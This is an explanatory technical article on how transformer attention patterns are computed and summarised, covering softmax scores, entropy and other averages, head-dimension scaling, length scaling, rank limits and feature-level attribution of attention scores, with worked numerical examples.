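# Interpreting Transformer Attention Patterns: What Averages over Positions and Heads Show and Hide

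## What is an attention pattern, and how do people summarise it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its characteristic operation, attention, carries information from one place in a text to another. The model computes how much each place draws on each other place, and these amounts form a square table of numbers between 0 and 1, called an attention pattern. A large model produces thousands of these patterns for a single text, so people who study them mostly work with sums and averages. What information a sum or an average keeps depends on how the model computes the numbers, so the mechanism comes first.

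### From a text to a row of weights

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and numbers their positions. At each position it keeps a running vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

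The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream vector xᵢ at position i by three learned matrices of its own and gets three much shorter vectors:

- a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ
- a key, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ
- a value, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the content. This description is useful mainly as a mnemonic, since all three are lists of numbers adjusted by training. The number of entries in each query or key vector is the head dimension, d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer with a head dimension of 64.

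To find out how much position i draws on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j (multiply matching entries, add the results) and divides by the square root of the head dimension:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k

This is the attention score. The division keeps scores from growing just because the vectors are longer. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns a row of scores into a row of weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total:

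Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The attention pattern is the full table A of attention weights, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1.

For example, suppose the head dimension is 2, the text has three tokens, and the query at the third position is (2, 0).

| Key position | Key | q · k | Score (÷ √2) | exp(score) | Weight |
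|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |

The exponentials add up to 22.03, and dividing each by that total gives weights of roughly 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19. The second key is at a right angle to the query, so its score is zero, but it still gets a weight of about 0.05 because the softmax gives every unmasked position a positive weight.

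Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights at 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19, because each exponential and their total grow by the same factor, e¹⁰, which cancels. The same is true of any other constant. As the monograph explains, standard implementations subtract the largest score in a row from every score before exponentiating, which keeps very large exponentials from overflowing and doesn't change the weights. A score of 2.83 therefore means nothing by itself, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row. Position 1's score is 2.83 higher than position 2's, so its weight is e^2.83, or about 17, times as large. The weights determine the scores only up to an unknown constant for each row.

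### The mask, the distance and the shared keys

Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a position must not draw on later positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every weight in the upper right half of the pattern, above the diagonal, is zero. If the query (2, 0) in the example were at position 2, the mask would remove the third key and the remaining weights would be 0.94 and 0.06. The first position can attend only to itself, so the only nonzero weight in the first row is always a 1.

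A plain dot product also doesn't depend on word order. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the most common solution in current models is rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. For given query and key vectors, the score then depends on the distance between the two positions, not on where they are in the text. Many models also save memory by using the grouped-query arrangement from *GQA* (2023), in which several query heads share one set of keys and one set of values. Each query head still has its own queries, and so its own attention pattern.

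### What the head does with the weights

Once it has its weights, the head multiplies each value vector by the weight for its position, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix W_O:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The model adds this vector to the residual stream at position i. If the three value vectors in the worked example were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted sum would be (0.955, 0.232), and the output matrix would turn that into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream.

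Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently, joining the sums from all the heads end to end into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the same result, so the heads of a layer work independently and their outputs are added together.

The same rewriting splits each head into two parts. Position encoding aside, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this product the QK circuit. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product, W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends somewhere. An attention pattern shows what the QK circuit does but not what the OV circuit does, so two heads with identical patterns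 can write quite different things.

### How many numbers there are

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer. It has 52 layers with 32 query heads each, which makes 1,664 attention patterns for every text. For a text of 2,000 tokens, a few pages, each pattern has 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million entries, and all of them together have about 6.7 billion. The causal mask sets just under half of these to zero. That leaves some 3.3 billion weights, and someone who read one per second without sleeping would need about 105 years. (Many of the model's layers restrict attention to a window of 2,048 tokens, but a text this short fits inside the window, so the count stands.)

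Larger models have more heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 with 88 layers of 96 heads, which gives 8,448 patterns. Text length has a larger effect on the number of entries, which quadruples when the text doubles in length.

### The common summaries

Each of these weights has five coordinates: query position, key position, head, layer and prompt. A summary collapses one or more of them. Summing a whole row over its key positions is uninformative because the total is always 1, so a summary of a row has to measure how its weights are distributed or add up only some of them.

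The table below defines the usual summaries, using examples that extend the three-token text above. The mask makes the first row of the pattern (1, 0, 0). We assume the second row is (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the third is the row calculated above, (0.768, 0.045, 0.187).

| Summary | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Column total | Sum of the weights that one key position receives from all query positions | 2.368, 0.445 and 0.187 for positions 1, 2 and 3 |
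| Mean weight by distance | Average weight that query positions give to the position d places back | For d = 1: (0.6 + 0.045) / 2 = 0.32 |
| Attention entropy | −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ for one row | Third row: 0.66, out of a possible log 3 = 1.10 |
| Share on a span | Sum of one row's weights over a chosen stretch of text | Third row, positions 1 and 2: 0.813 |
| Head average | Mean of several heads' patterns, entry by entry | With a second head whose third row is (0, 0, 1): (0.384, 0.023, 0.593) |

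People then usually average the result again, over layers or over prompts. Prompts differ in length and wording, so entry (40, 12) of one pattern has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers therefore tend to compute a number for each prompt and average those numbers instead of the patterns.

Researchers have long disputed whether attention patterns explain a model's output. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) note in *In Transformer We Trust?* that attention weights are still widely used as a practical tool for debugging and analysis.

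The column total is used mainly in engineering. A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. To save memory, some systems discard the tokens that seem to matter least. *Compactor* (2025) describes several ways of choosing them. A method called H2O adds up the attention each key has received from all queries, SnapKV counts only the last few queries, and Compactor itself drops the causal mask and sums the columns of the full table. *AhaKV* (2025) calls H2O's total the "accumulated attention score", although it is a sum of weights, taken after the softmax.

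Interpretability researchers use distances and spans to sort heads into types. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words, fill in a hidden amino acid inside a repeated segment. Of the 1,152 heads in the model ESM-3, they kept the 149 that their search for important components consistently identified. They described each head by a few numbers computed over a dataset of proteins, including how consistently it attended at fixed offsets, how concentrated its attention was, and how much went to the tokens at the boundaries of the sequence. They also included each head's contribution to the prediction, which can't be read from the attention weights. A clustering algorithm then found three groups: 99 heads that attend mostly at fixed offsets, 43 that favour particular amino acids,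 and a few induction heads, which attend from a position in one copy of the repeat to the matching position in the other.

Similar numbers are now available for many heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining heads across a whole dataset. The code Anthropic released, *headvis*, reports an induction score, a previous-token score and an entropy for each head, among other things. The previous-token score is essentially the mean weight at distance 1. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

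In image models, the positions are patches of a picture. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs each head's mean attention distance with its entropy, because a head that attends only to nearby patches has a short mean distance but can still have high entropy if it spreads its weight thinly over all of them.

Entropy is the summary whose calculation most needs checking, because papers do the steps in different orders. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) first averages all the heads in a layer, then takes the entropy of the averaged row. It uses the result to choose which layer a text-generation method should draw on, and tries both the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy layers. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason through reinforcement learning,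 also averages the heads first.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tabular data, instead computes the entropy of each row in each sample and then averages the entropies. According to its appendix, averaging the samples' patterns first is incorrect, because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. If one row puts all its weight on the first of two positions and another puts all its weight on the second, each has entropy 0, so the average of their entropies is 0. Averaging the rows first gives (0.5, 0.5), which has entropy log 2, or about 0.69, even though neither row spreads its weight. Averaging the heads' patterns first is not exactly a mistake, since someone may want to know how widely a layer's heads attend between them, but this is a different quantity from the heads' average entropy.

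The entropy formula also varies between papers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) tries to predict from attention whether a model's answer is right. It computes the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ², for each head and then averages over the tokens of the question, the thinking or the answer. For the row in the worked example, this gives 0.47, while the ordinary formula gives 0.66. Some papers also divide by log n so that a uniform row scores 1 at any length, which changes the 0.66 to 0.60.

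## What does the head's dimension do to the scores?

The entropy of a row depends on how far apart its scores are. That spread depends on the head dimension, because the dot product that produces each score adds one term per dimension. The head dimension also limits which tables of scores a head can produce.

### Why the formula divides by √d_k

The dot product of a query and a key is a sum of d_k products, where d_k is the head dimension. Suppose every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, as is roughly true before training. Each product then has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent terms add, so q · k has variance d_k and standard deviation √d_k, which is 8 for a head dimension of 64 and 11.3 for 128. Dividing q · k by √d_k brings the variance back to 1 at any head dimension.

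Vaswani and colleagues gave this argument in a footnote to explain a training problem. An older kind of attention, which computes each score with a small neural network, did better than unscaled dot products when d_k was large. They suspected that large dot products were pushing the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny. The derivative of a weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is close to zero when A is close to 0 or 1. If a head starts out with all its weight on one position, training therefore does little to shift its attention elsewhere.

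### From the spread of the scores to the spread of the attention

How much does a standard deviation of 8 matter? Suppose a row has n scores, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The logarithm of a weight is its score minus the logarithm of the row's total, so the entropy of the row is

H = log Σₘ exp(sₘ) − Σⱼ Aⱼ sⱼ

For large n the total is about n·exp(σ²/2), which makes the first term log n + σ²/2. The second term is the average score, counting each position by its weight. Multiplying a bell curve by eˢ moves its centre from 0 to σ², so this average is about σ². Subtracting gives

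H ≈ log n − σ²/2

The exponential of a row's entropy is easy to interpret because it equals n when the row spreads its weight evenly over n positions. With n = 1,024, it is 1,024 × e^(−1/2), or about 621 positions, when σ = 1, and about 139 when σ = 2.

The formula fails for large σ, where it gives a negative value. It requires most of the weight to lie on scores near σ², but the largest of n normal scores is only about σ√(2 log n). Once σ exceeds √(2 log n), which is about 3.7 for 1,024 positions, no scores are near σ² and the few largest receive most of the weight.

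*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses both sides of the threshold by treating a row of attention as a random energy model, a statistical physics model in which every state has a random energy. It uses the sum of the squared weights in a row, which is 1 if one position has all the weight and 1/n if the row is uniform. For very long texts with unrelated tokens, this sum goes to 0 below the threshold and averages 1 − √(2 log n)/σ above it. An unscaled head with d_k = 64 has σ = 8, so at 1,024 positions the sum is about 1 − 3.7/8 = 0.53. A row that splits its weight evenly between two positions has a sum of 0.5. So an untrained head effectively attends to about two positions, picked by chance, if the scores are not divided by √d_k, and to about 621 if they are.

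The change is less abrupt in texts of realistic length. Giorlandino and Goldt expect the smooth approximation to start failing at about half the threshold (1.9 here), so the figure of 139 for σ = 2 is already rough.

They also trained a one-layer transformer to fill in hidden words in children's stories, starting from different weights. When the initial query and key weights were large, the attention entropy quickly fell to near zero and the model learned badly. Small initial weights worked better, but they have a drawback in deep models. They make attention nearly uniform, so every position receives nearly the same average of the text, and the model has to rely on the residual stream to keep the positions distinct.

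### Training breaks the assumption

A trained head is useful because its queries and keys are not independent. If each query coordinate has correlation ρ with the matching key coordinate, each product has mean ρ, the dot product has mean ρ·d_k, and the scaled score has mean ρ√d_k. For ρ = 0.5, the mean scaled score is 4 when d_k = 64 and 5.7 when d_k = 128.

The softmax turns this difference in scores into a large difference in attention. Suppose the other 1,023 positions in the row have independent scores with σ = 1. A key with a score of 5.7, as in the wider head, gets about 15% of the attention, and a key with a score of 4, as in the narrower head, gets about 3%. The wider head attends to the key almost five times as much, even though the query and key match equally well in both heads.

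*Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposes dividing attention scores by the head dimension d_k instead of √d_k. This is part of the maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules for scaling weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small model still work on a much larger one. The paper measured how much attention scores changed during the first few training steps in transformers of different widths. The change grew with width after a single step under the standard rules, but stayed about the same across widths under the new ones.

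Dividing by d_k has the drawback of making the scores small at the start of training, when queries and keys are still unrelated. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1/√d_k, or 0.125 for d_k = 64. *u-μP* (2024), which builds on the same parametrisation, reports that attention is effectively uniform at that point. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) reports that the starting scores go to zero as models get wider, which makes all the heads identical. Dividing by √d_k keeps the heads' starting scores random, and the paper finds that training still changes them by a meaningful amount, so it argues that the stronger division isn't strictly necessary.

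No fixed power of d_k can suit both the stage when queries and keys are unrelated and the stage when they are aligned. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) uses queries and keys of length 1, whose dot product is about 1/√d_k in size when they are unrelated and can change by up to about 1 as they align. Multiplying by √d_k would make the scores of unrelated pairs about 1 in size, but it would give perfectly aligned pairs a score of √d_k.

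### Normalised queries and keys

Scores also depend on the lengths of the query and key vectors, which training can change freely. In the three-token example above, the query (2, 0) produced weights of 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19. Doubling the query to (4, 0) keeps its direction but changes the weights to 0.94, 0.003 and 0.06. A longer query sharpens its whole row of weights, while a longer key moves every query's score for that key further from zero.

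In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) give the divisor that standardises the scores as √d_k · s_Q · s_K, where s_Q and s_K are the typical sizes of the query and key coordinates. The usual √d_k is the special case in which both sizes are 1.

Many recent models remove the lengths from the calculation. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length and then multiplies the result by a learned number, the gain. If the standard length is 1, the score is

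sᵢⱼ = g · cos(qᵢ, kⱼ)

and can't be larger than g. The gain is not directly comparable between models, because they normalise differently. Kim and colleagues' own architecture sets the root mean square of the coordinates to 1, so that each vector has length √d_k, and keeps the division by √d_k. A gain of 1 then allows scores up to 8 when d_k = 64, compared with 1 in the formula above.

Normalisation is mainly meant to keep training stable. *QUEST* (2026) points out that the training update to the queries depends on the keys and vice versa, so large keys can make related queries grow, and the attention can collapse onto a few positions. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for making predictions from tables, learned score multipliers grew excessively in longer runs and larger models. Without normalisation, this growth preceded sudden jumps in the gradient and the training loss.

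*QUEST* argues that normalisation gives all tokens the same sharpness, whether the model learns a gain for each head or one for each coordinate, shared by a layer's heads. An ordinary head can attend sharply from one word and diffusely from another by varying the length of the query. Normalisation also doesn't fit every architecture. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) notes that multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design, is hard to normalise because it never fully computes its queries and keys when the model is running. The paper instead adjusts the learning rate of the query weights according to the size of the key weights, and the reverse. This takes less computation but doesn't quite match the performance of normalisation in standard attention.

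### Longer texts need sharper scores

A cap on the scores becomes a problem as the text gets longer. Suppose one key matches the query perfectly and has score g, while all the other keys are at right angles to the query and have score 0. For the matching key to get 90% of the weight, g must be 9.1 in a text of 1,024 tokens and 13.3 in a text of 65,536. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds and nothing rescales them, the entropy divided by log n tends to 1 as n grows. By this measure, even heads that are selective in short texts become close to uniform in long enough ones under these conditions.

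Chi, Fan and Rudnicky measured the effect in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023). They tested Flan-T5-XL, an open model, on three retrieval tasks with texts of 512 and about 15,000 tokens. On the task of finding a conversation's first topic, the average attention entropy rose from 3.47 to 6.63 with the longer texts, and the average largest weight in a row fell from 0.28 to 0.12. The entropy rose by 3.16 on this task and by 3.57 and 2.88 on the other two. The formula log n − σ²/2 predicts a rise of log(15,000/512), or 3.38, if the spread of the scores doesn't change. The Gaussian model is crude, but its prediction is about the right size.

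The natural remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Chi and colleagues chose the factor by matching either the average entropy or the average largest weight to its value at 512 tokens. Matching the largest weight worked better. For the smaller Flan-T5-Large, doing so raised average retrieval accuracy from 76% to 92%, while matching the entropy lowered it to 48%. So restoring a model's usual entropy doesn't necessarily restore the attention it needs for the task.

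In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between entropy and performance. They trained small models on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With ordinary attention, the entropy of a row changed by 0.71 on average at 16,000 tokens and by 2.64 at 64,000. A logarithmic scaling factor cut both figures roughly in half and recovered some of the lost retrieval performance. In two designs that attend to a limited number of blocks of text, entropy changed by only 0.31 and 0.20 at 64,000 tokens. Yet on the simplest retrieval task at 128,000 tokens, one scored 9% and the other 100%. The weaker design was selecting the wrong blocks, which can't be detected from entropy.

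Published recommendations for how fast the factor should grow range from √(log n) to (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the scores are distributed near the top of a row.

Their argument counts competitors. Let N(t) be the number of positions whose score is within t of the row's highest score, including the highest itself. If a factor β multiplies all the scores, each position at distance t has e^(−βt) times the weight of the top one. A group of N(t) positions can therefore rival the top position as long as N(t)·e^(−βt) is at least 1, or in other words, as long as β is at most log N(t)/t. The critical value is the largest such ratio:

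Λ = max over t > 0 of log N(t) / t

As the text gets longer, the top competitors stay tied if β grows more slowly than Λ, and the entropy goes to zero if β grows faster. β avoids both outcomes only if it grows at the same rate as Λ. Three simple cases reproduce the competing laws.

| Scores below the row's maximum | Required growth of β | Where this growth rate appears |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed, so the distance from the maximum to the bulk grows like √(log n) | √(log n) | Giorlandino and Goldt's analysis |
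| All at the same fixed distance | log n | The length scaling built into Qwen, a family of open models |
| All at one distance, which shrinks like 1/log n | (log n)² | YaRN, a method for extending a model's context |

Hayase and Karakida then tested real models. For Qwen-7B-Chat on texts two to four times longer than its training window, the best exponent of log n was between 2 and 2.5. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch with a learnable factor at each position, it was 0.4 to 0.5. Exponents estimated from the attention scores alone agreed fairly well, at 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the GPT model. The exponent is hard to estimate precisely because log n changes so slowly. At 32,768 tokens, Qwen's scores need multiplying by 1.15 if the exponent is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 2. The theory takes the scores as given, so predicting the right exponent for a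 new model requires measuring that model's scores first.

A single scaling factor for the whole model is a compromise because heads differ in how many positions they attend to. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, measured the effective number of positions for heads in Llama-3-8B as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. For one head in the first layer, this number was a few hundred and grew roughly in proportion to the text's length. For a head in layer 29, it stayed between 1 and 2 at every length. Their method learns a separate scaling for each head, since a head that looks for one item has to sharpen its attention as the text grows, while a head that gathers information from the whole text has to keep its attention broad. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* also learns one length coefficient per head.

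### Comparing heads, models and lengths

Differences between scores in the same row can be compared across heads and models because they determine the ratios of the weights. This holds only for final scores, taken after every division, normalisation and gain. In a standard head, a difference of 16 between raw dot products becomes 2 when d_k = 64, but only about 1.4 when d_k = 128.

A score alone is a poor guide to how much attention a position gets, because that also depends on the other scores in the row. Among normally distributed scores with mean 0 and σ = 1, a score of 5 gets 8% of the attention in a row of 1,024 positions and 0.14% in a row of 65,536. Heads with large gains or long vectors also dominate an average of raw scores across heads.

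Entropy is harder to compare between heads, because a lower value may reflect a better match or only a larger gain. Differences in text length also complicate the comparison, even after the usual correction of dividing by log n. The table compares a diffuse head, whose scores keep a normal distribution with σ = 2, with a focused head, whose entropy is 0.5 at any length.

| Head | Positions | Entropy | Entropy ÷ log n | log n − entropy |
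|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 1,024 | 4.93 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Diffuse | 65,536 | 9.09 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Focused | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 6.43 |
| Focused | 65,536 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10.59 |

Dividing by log n makes the diffuse head look less selective in the longer text, although its scores follow the same distribution. Subtracting the entropy from log n fixes this but makes the focused head appear to change a lot. No single correction works for both, and Llama-3-8B has heads of both kinds. Comparing entropies at equal lengths, or plotting them against length, is safer. The same caution applies within a single causal pattern, because the maximum entropy is log 10 = 2.3 in the tenth row and 6.9 in the thousandth.

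### Which patterns can a head form?

Normalisation and gains change how sharp a head is, but there is another limit they don't remove. If Q is the table of all the queries in a text and K the table of all the keys, each with n rows and d_k columns, the full table of scores is

S = QKᵀ / √d_k

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of S can't exceed d_k, however long the text is. With 2,000 tokens and d_k = 64, the 256,000 numbers in Q and K determine all 4 million entries of S. Rotary position encoding doesn't change this limit, because it only rotates the queries and keys before the dot product. T5 models are an exception, because after the dot product they add a learned number to each score based on the distance between the two positions.

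The softmax can raise the rank. Take a head with d_k = 1, and let the three queries and the three keys both be 0, 1 and 2 (ignoring the mask). Every row of scores is a multiple of (0, 1, 2), so S has rank 1. The weights are

| Query | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

and this table has rank 3. The head is still very limited, though. A positive query always prefers the largest key and a negative query always prefers the smallest, so no query can give the middle key the most weight. The rank of the attention pattern therefore says little about what a head can do, and the constraint is easier to see in the scores.

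In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about one text of n tokens and a single head whose dimension d_k equals the dimension d of the token vectors. If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any pattern of strictly positive weights exactly, given suitable query and key matrices. If d is less than n, then for some texts, no choice of these matrices produces certain patterns.

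The proof of the positive half works backwards. The logarithms of the desired weights, plus any constant for each query, are valid scores, and with enough dimensions the head can produce any table of scores. This also shows where the limit lies when there are too few dimensions. A head can form a pattern A only if log A, after adding some constant to each row, has rank d_k or less. Most patterns over more than d_k + 1 positions fail this test. (The causal mask loosens it a little, because the scores above the diagonal can be anything.)

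To prove that some attention patterns are impossible, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a two-token text in which one token's vector is zero. That token's query is also zero, so it has to attend equally to both positions. This example is enough to prove the theorem, but it is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show whether the impossible patterns would be useful to a model.

Their experiments suggest that narrower heads reduce performance only slightly. They trained BERT-large, a text-reading model with 1,024-dimensional token vectors, with 8, 16 and 32 heads, shrinking the head dimension from 128 to 64 to 32 to keep the number of parameters fixed. Scores on a question-answering benchmark fell from 90.9 to 90.6 to 90.5. Most of the training used texts of 128 tokens, so only the 8-head version had a head dimension as large as the text length. They recommended setting the head dimension to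 the text length, which would take a great deal of computation today. A model with an 8,192-token window would need heads 64 times as wide as those in the 8-head version.

### Sharp patterns need few dimensions

Models can work with much narrower heads partly because many useful attention patterns are sparse. If each query only needs to pick out one key, the exact weights on the others don't matter as long as they are small.

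Even in two dimensions, a query can give any one key the highest score if the keys are spaced evenly around a circle and the query points at that key. But with 1,000 keys, the neighbours are so close that the target key would need a score of about 150,000 to get 90% of the attention weight. More dimensions leave room for keys that are nearly at right angles to each other.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a construction that separates each query's matching key from the others. Each item gets a random key whose coordinates are each +1 or −1, and each query is a copy of its target's key. The matching dot product is exactly d_k, the head dimension, while the others are random sums of about √d_k in size. A head dimension proportional to the logarithm of the number of items is enough to keep every matching score clearly above every non-matching one.

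With d_k = 64 and 1,000 keys, the matching key has a scaled score of 8, and the other keys' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The matching key then gets about 64% of the weight, and doubling the query vector's norm raises this to more than 99%. This is consistent with the bottleneck theorem, which concerns whether a head can reproduce every weight exactly.

The construction assumes that every item has its own dimension in the residual stream. Real models have far fewer dimensions than items to represent, so the items' vectors overlap. Adler's main results cover this case. A layer has to store a fixed list of relations, in each of which one item should attend to another, and recover the right ones in any text containing those items. This requires the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times d_k, to grow in proportion to the number of relations divided by the dimension of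 the residual stream, up to logarithmic factors.

For a fixed total key dimension, many small heads can store more relations than a few large ones, even if each item has only one target. Overlapping vectors interfere, and splitting the relations among more heads leaves less interference in each. In Adler's experiments, accuracy jumped once the total key dimension reached a threshold, and multiple heads kept their advantage in a full transformer block using frozen word vectors from GPT-2. If trained models use their heads in this way, having dozens of heads in a layer doesn't mean the model needs to attend to dozens of positions at once, and one head's pattern may mix several unrelated relations.

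Some tasks need wide heads. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on in-context regression. The prompt contains a series of random vectors, each followed by its dot product with a hidden vector, and the model has to predict the dot product for a new vector. Across a range of model sizes, the transformers were accurate only once the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the input vectors. Kuang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that a single attention layer can't find the nearest neighbour of a point on a high-dimensional sphere, even approximately, unless the head dimension is about as large as the sphere's.

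In Adler's setting, the list of items is fixed, so each item can get a short code during training. The vectors in the regression task are new in every prompt and can point in any direction, so any short code loses information that the task requires. Kuang and colleagues replaced the product of the query and key matrices with other matrices that take little computation but have high or full rank, and these did better than standard attention for the same amount of computation.

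Language lies somewhere between these cases. A head that attends to the previous occurrence of a word can identify words with a short code, since the vocabulary is fixed. A head that compares the meanings of whole passages has to compress them into d_k numbers. Ignoring position encoding, if two positions differ only in directions that the key matrix discards, any given query gives both the same weight.

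## What does a single score hide about why a head attended?

The d_k numbers in a query or key can encode several properties of a position at once, and the attention score adds up the matches on all of them. In a head of dimension 2, the query (2, 2) has a dot product of 4 with both the key (2, 0) and the key (0, 2), so both keys score 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. But one key matches the query only in the first coordinate and the other only in the second, so the head attends to them for different reasons.

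The d_k products that sum to a score don't individually explain why the head attended. Position encoding aside, applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys changes the individual products but none of the scores, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Researchers therefore break the score into other units that they may be able to name.

### Expanding the score into features

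The most common units are features, directions in the model's activations that stand for recognisable properties such as "first name". A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, approximates the residual stream vector at a position by a sum of relatively few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature f has a direction v_f and an activation a_f(i), which measures how strongly it is present at position i. A constant bias b and an error eᵢ make up the rest:

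xᵢ = Σ_f a_f(i) v_f + b + eᵢ

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the vector at the query position and linear in the vector at the key position. Substituting the sum at both positions and multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d_k) Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) (v_fᵀ M v_g) + terms containing b or e

where M = W_Qᵀ W_K is the head's QK circuit. The weights alone determine v_fᵀ M v_g, which can be positive or negative. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs, or 2,704 terms including the biases and errors. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 with rules that name one feature on each side. It notes that such rules can't capture attention that depends on the balance between positive and negative pairs.

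Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues call these terms QK attributions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They sort the terms by size and label the features, so a researcher can see which pairs of features have the largest terms. If the model normalises the residual stream before computing queries and keys, they first replace that step with a linear approximation. Rotary position encoding complicates the analysis because it makes M depend on the distance between the two positions.

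To decide which heads to examine, they use attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer contribute to later features and finally to the output. Earlier versions of these graphs took the attention patterns as given and added all the heads together. Kamath and colleagues split each connection into head loadings, one for each head. If the source feature s is at position p and the target feature t is at position q in the next layer, a head's loading is

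a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_qp

The middle factor measures how strongly the head's OV circuit maps s to t, and the last factor is the attention weight. Loadings are computed only between adjacent layers because the number of paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### What the feature pairs look like

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An induction head would be expected to attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but the attention pattern doesn't show how the head finds that position. According to the QK attributions, an earlier group of heads attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", mainly because "first name" features at the query interact with "title preceding name" features at the key. These heads add information at the "Sally" position that it is the name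 of an aunt. Two kinds of interaction then raise the attention score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". One raises the score for any name, and the other raises it for names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but in fewer than half as many if they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, so they suspect that later heads otherwise compensate.

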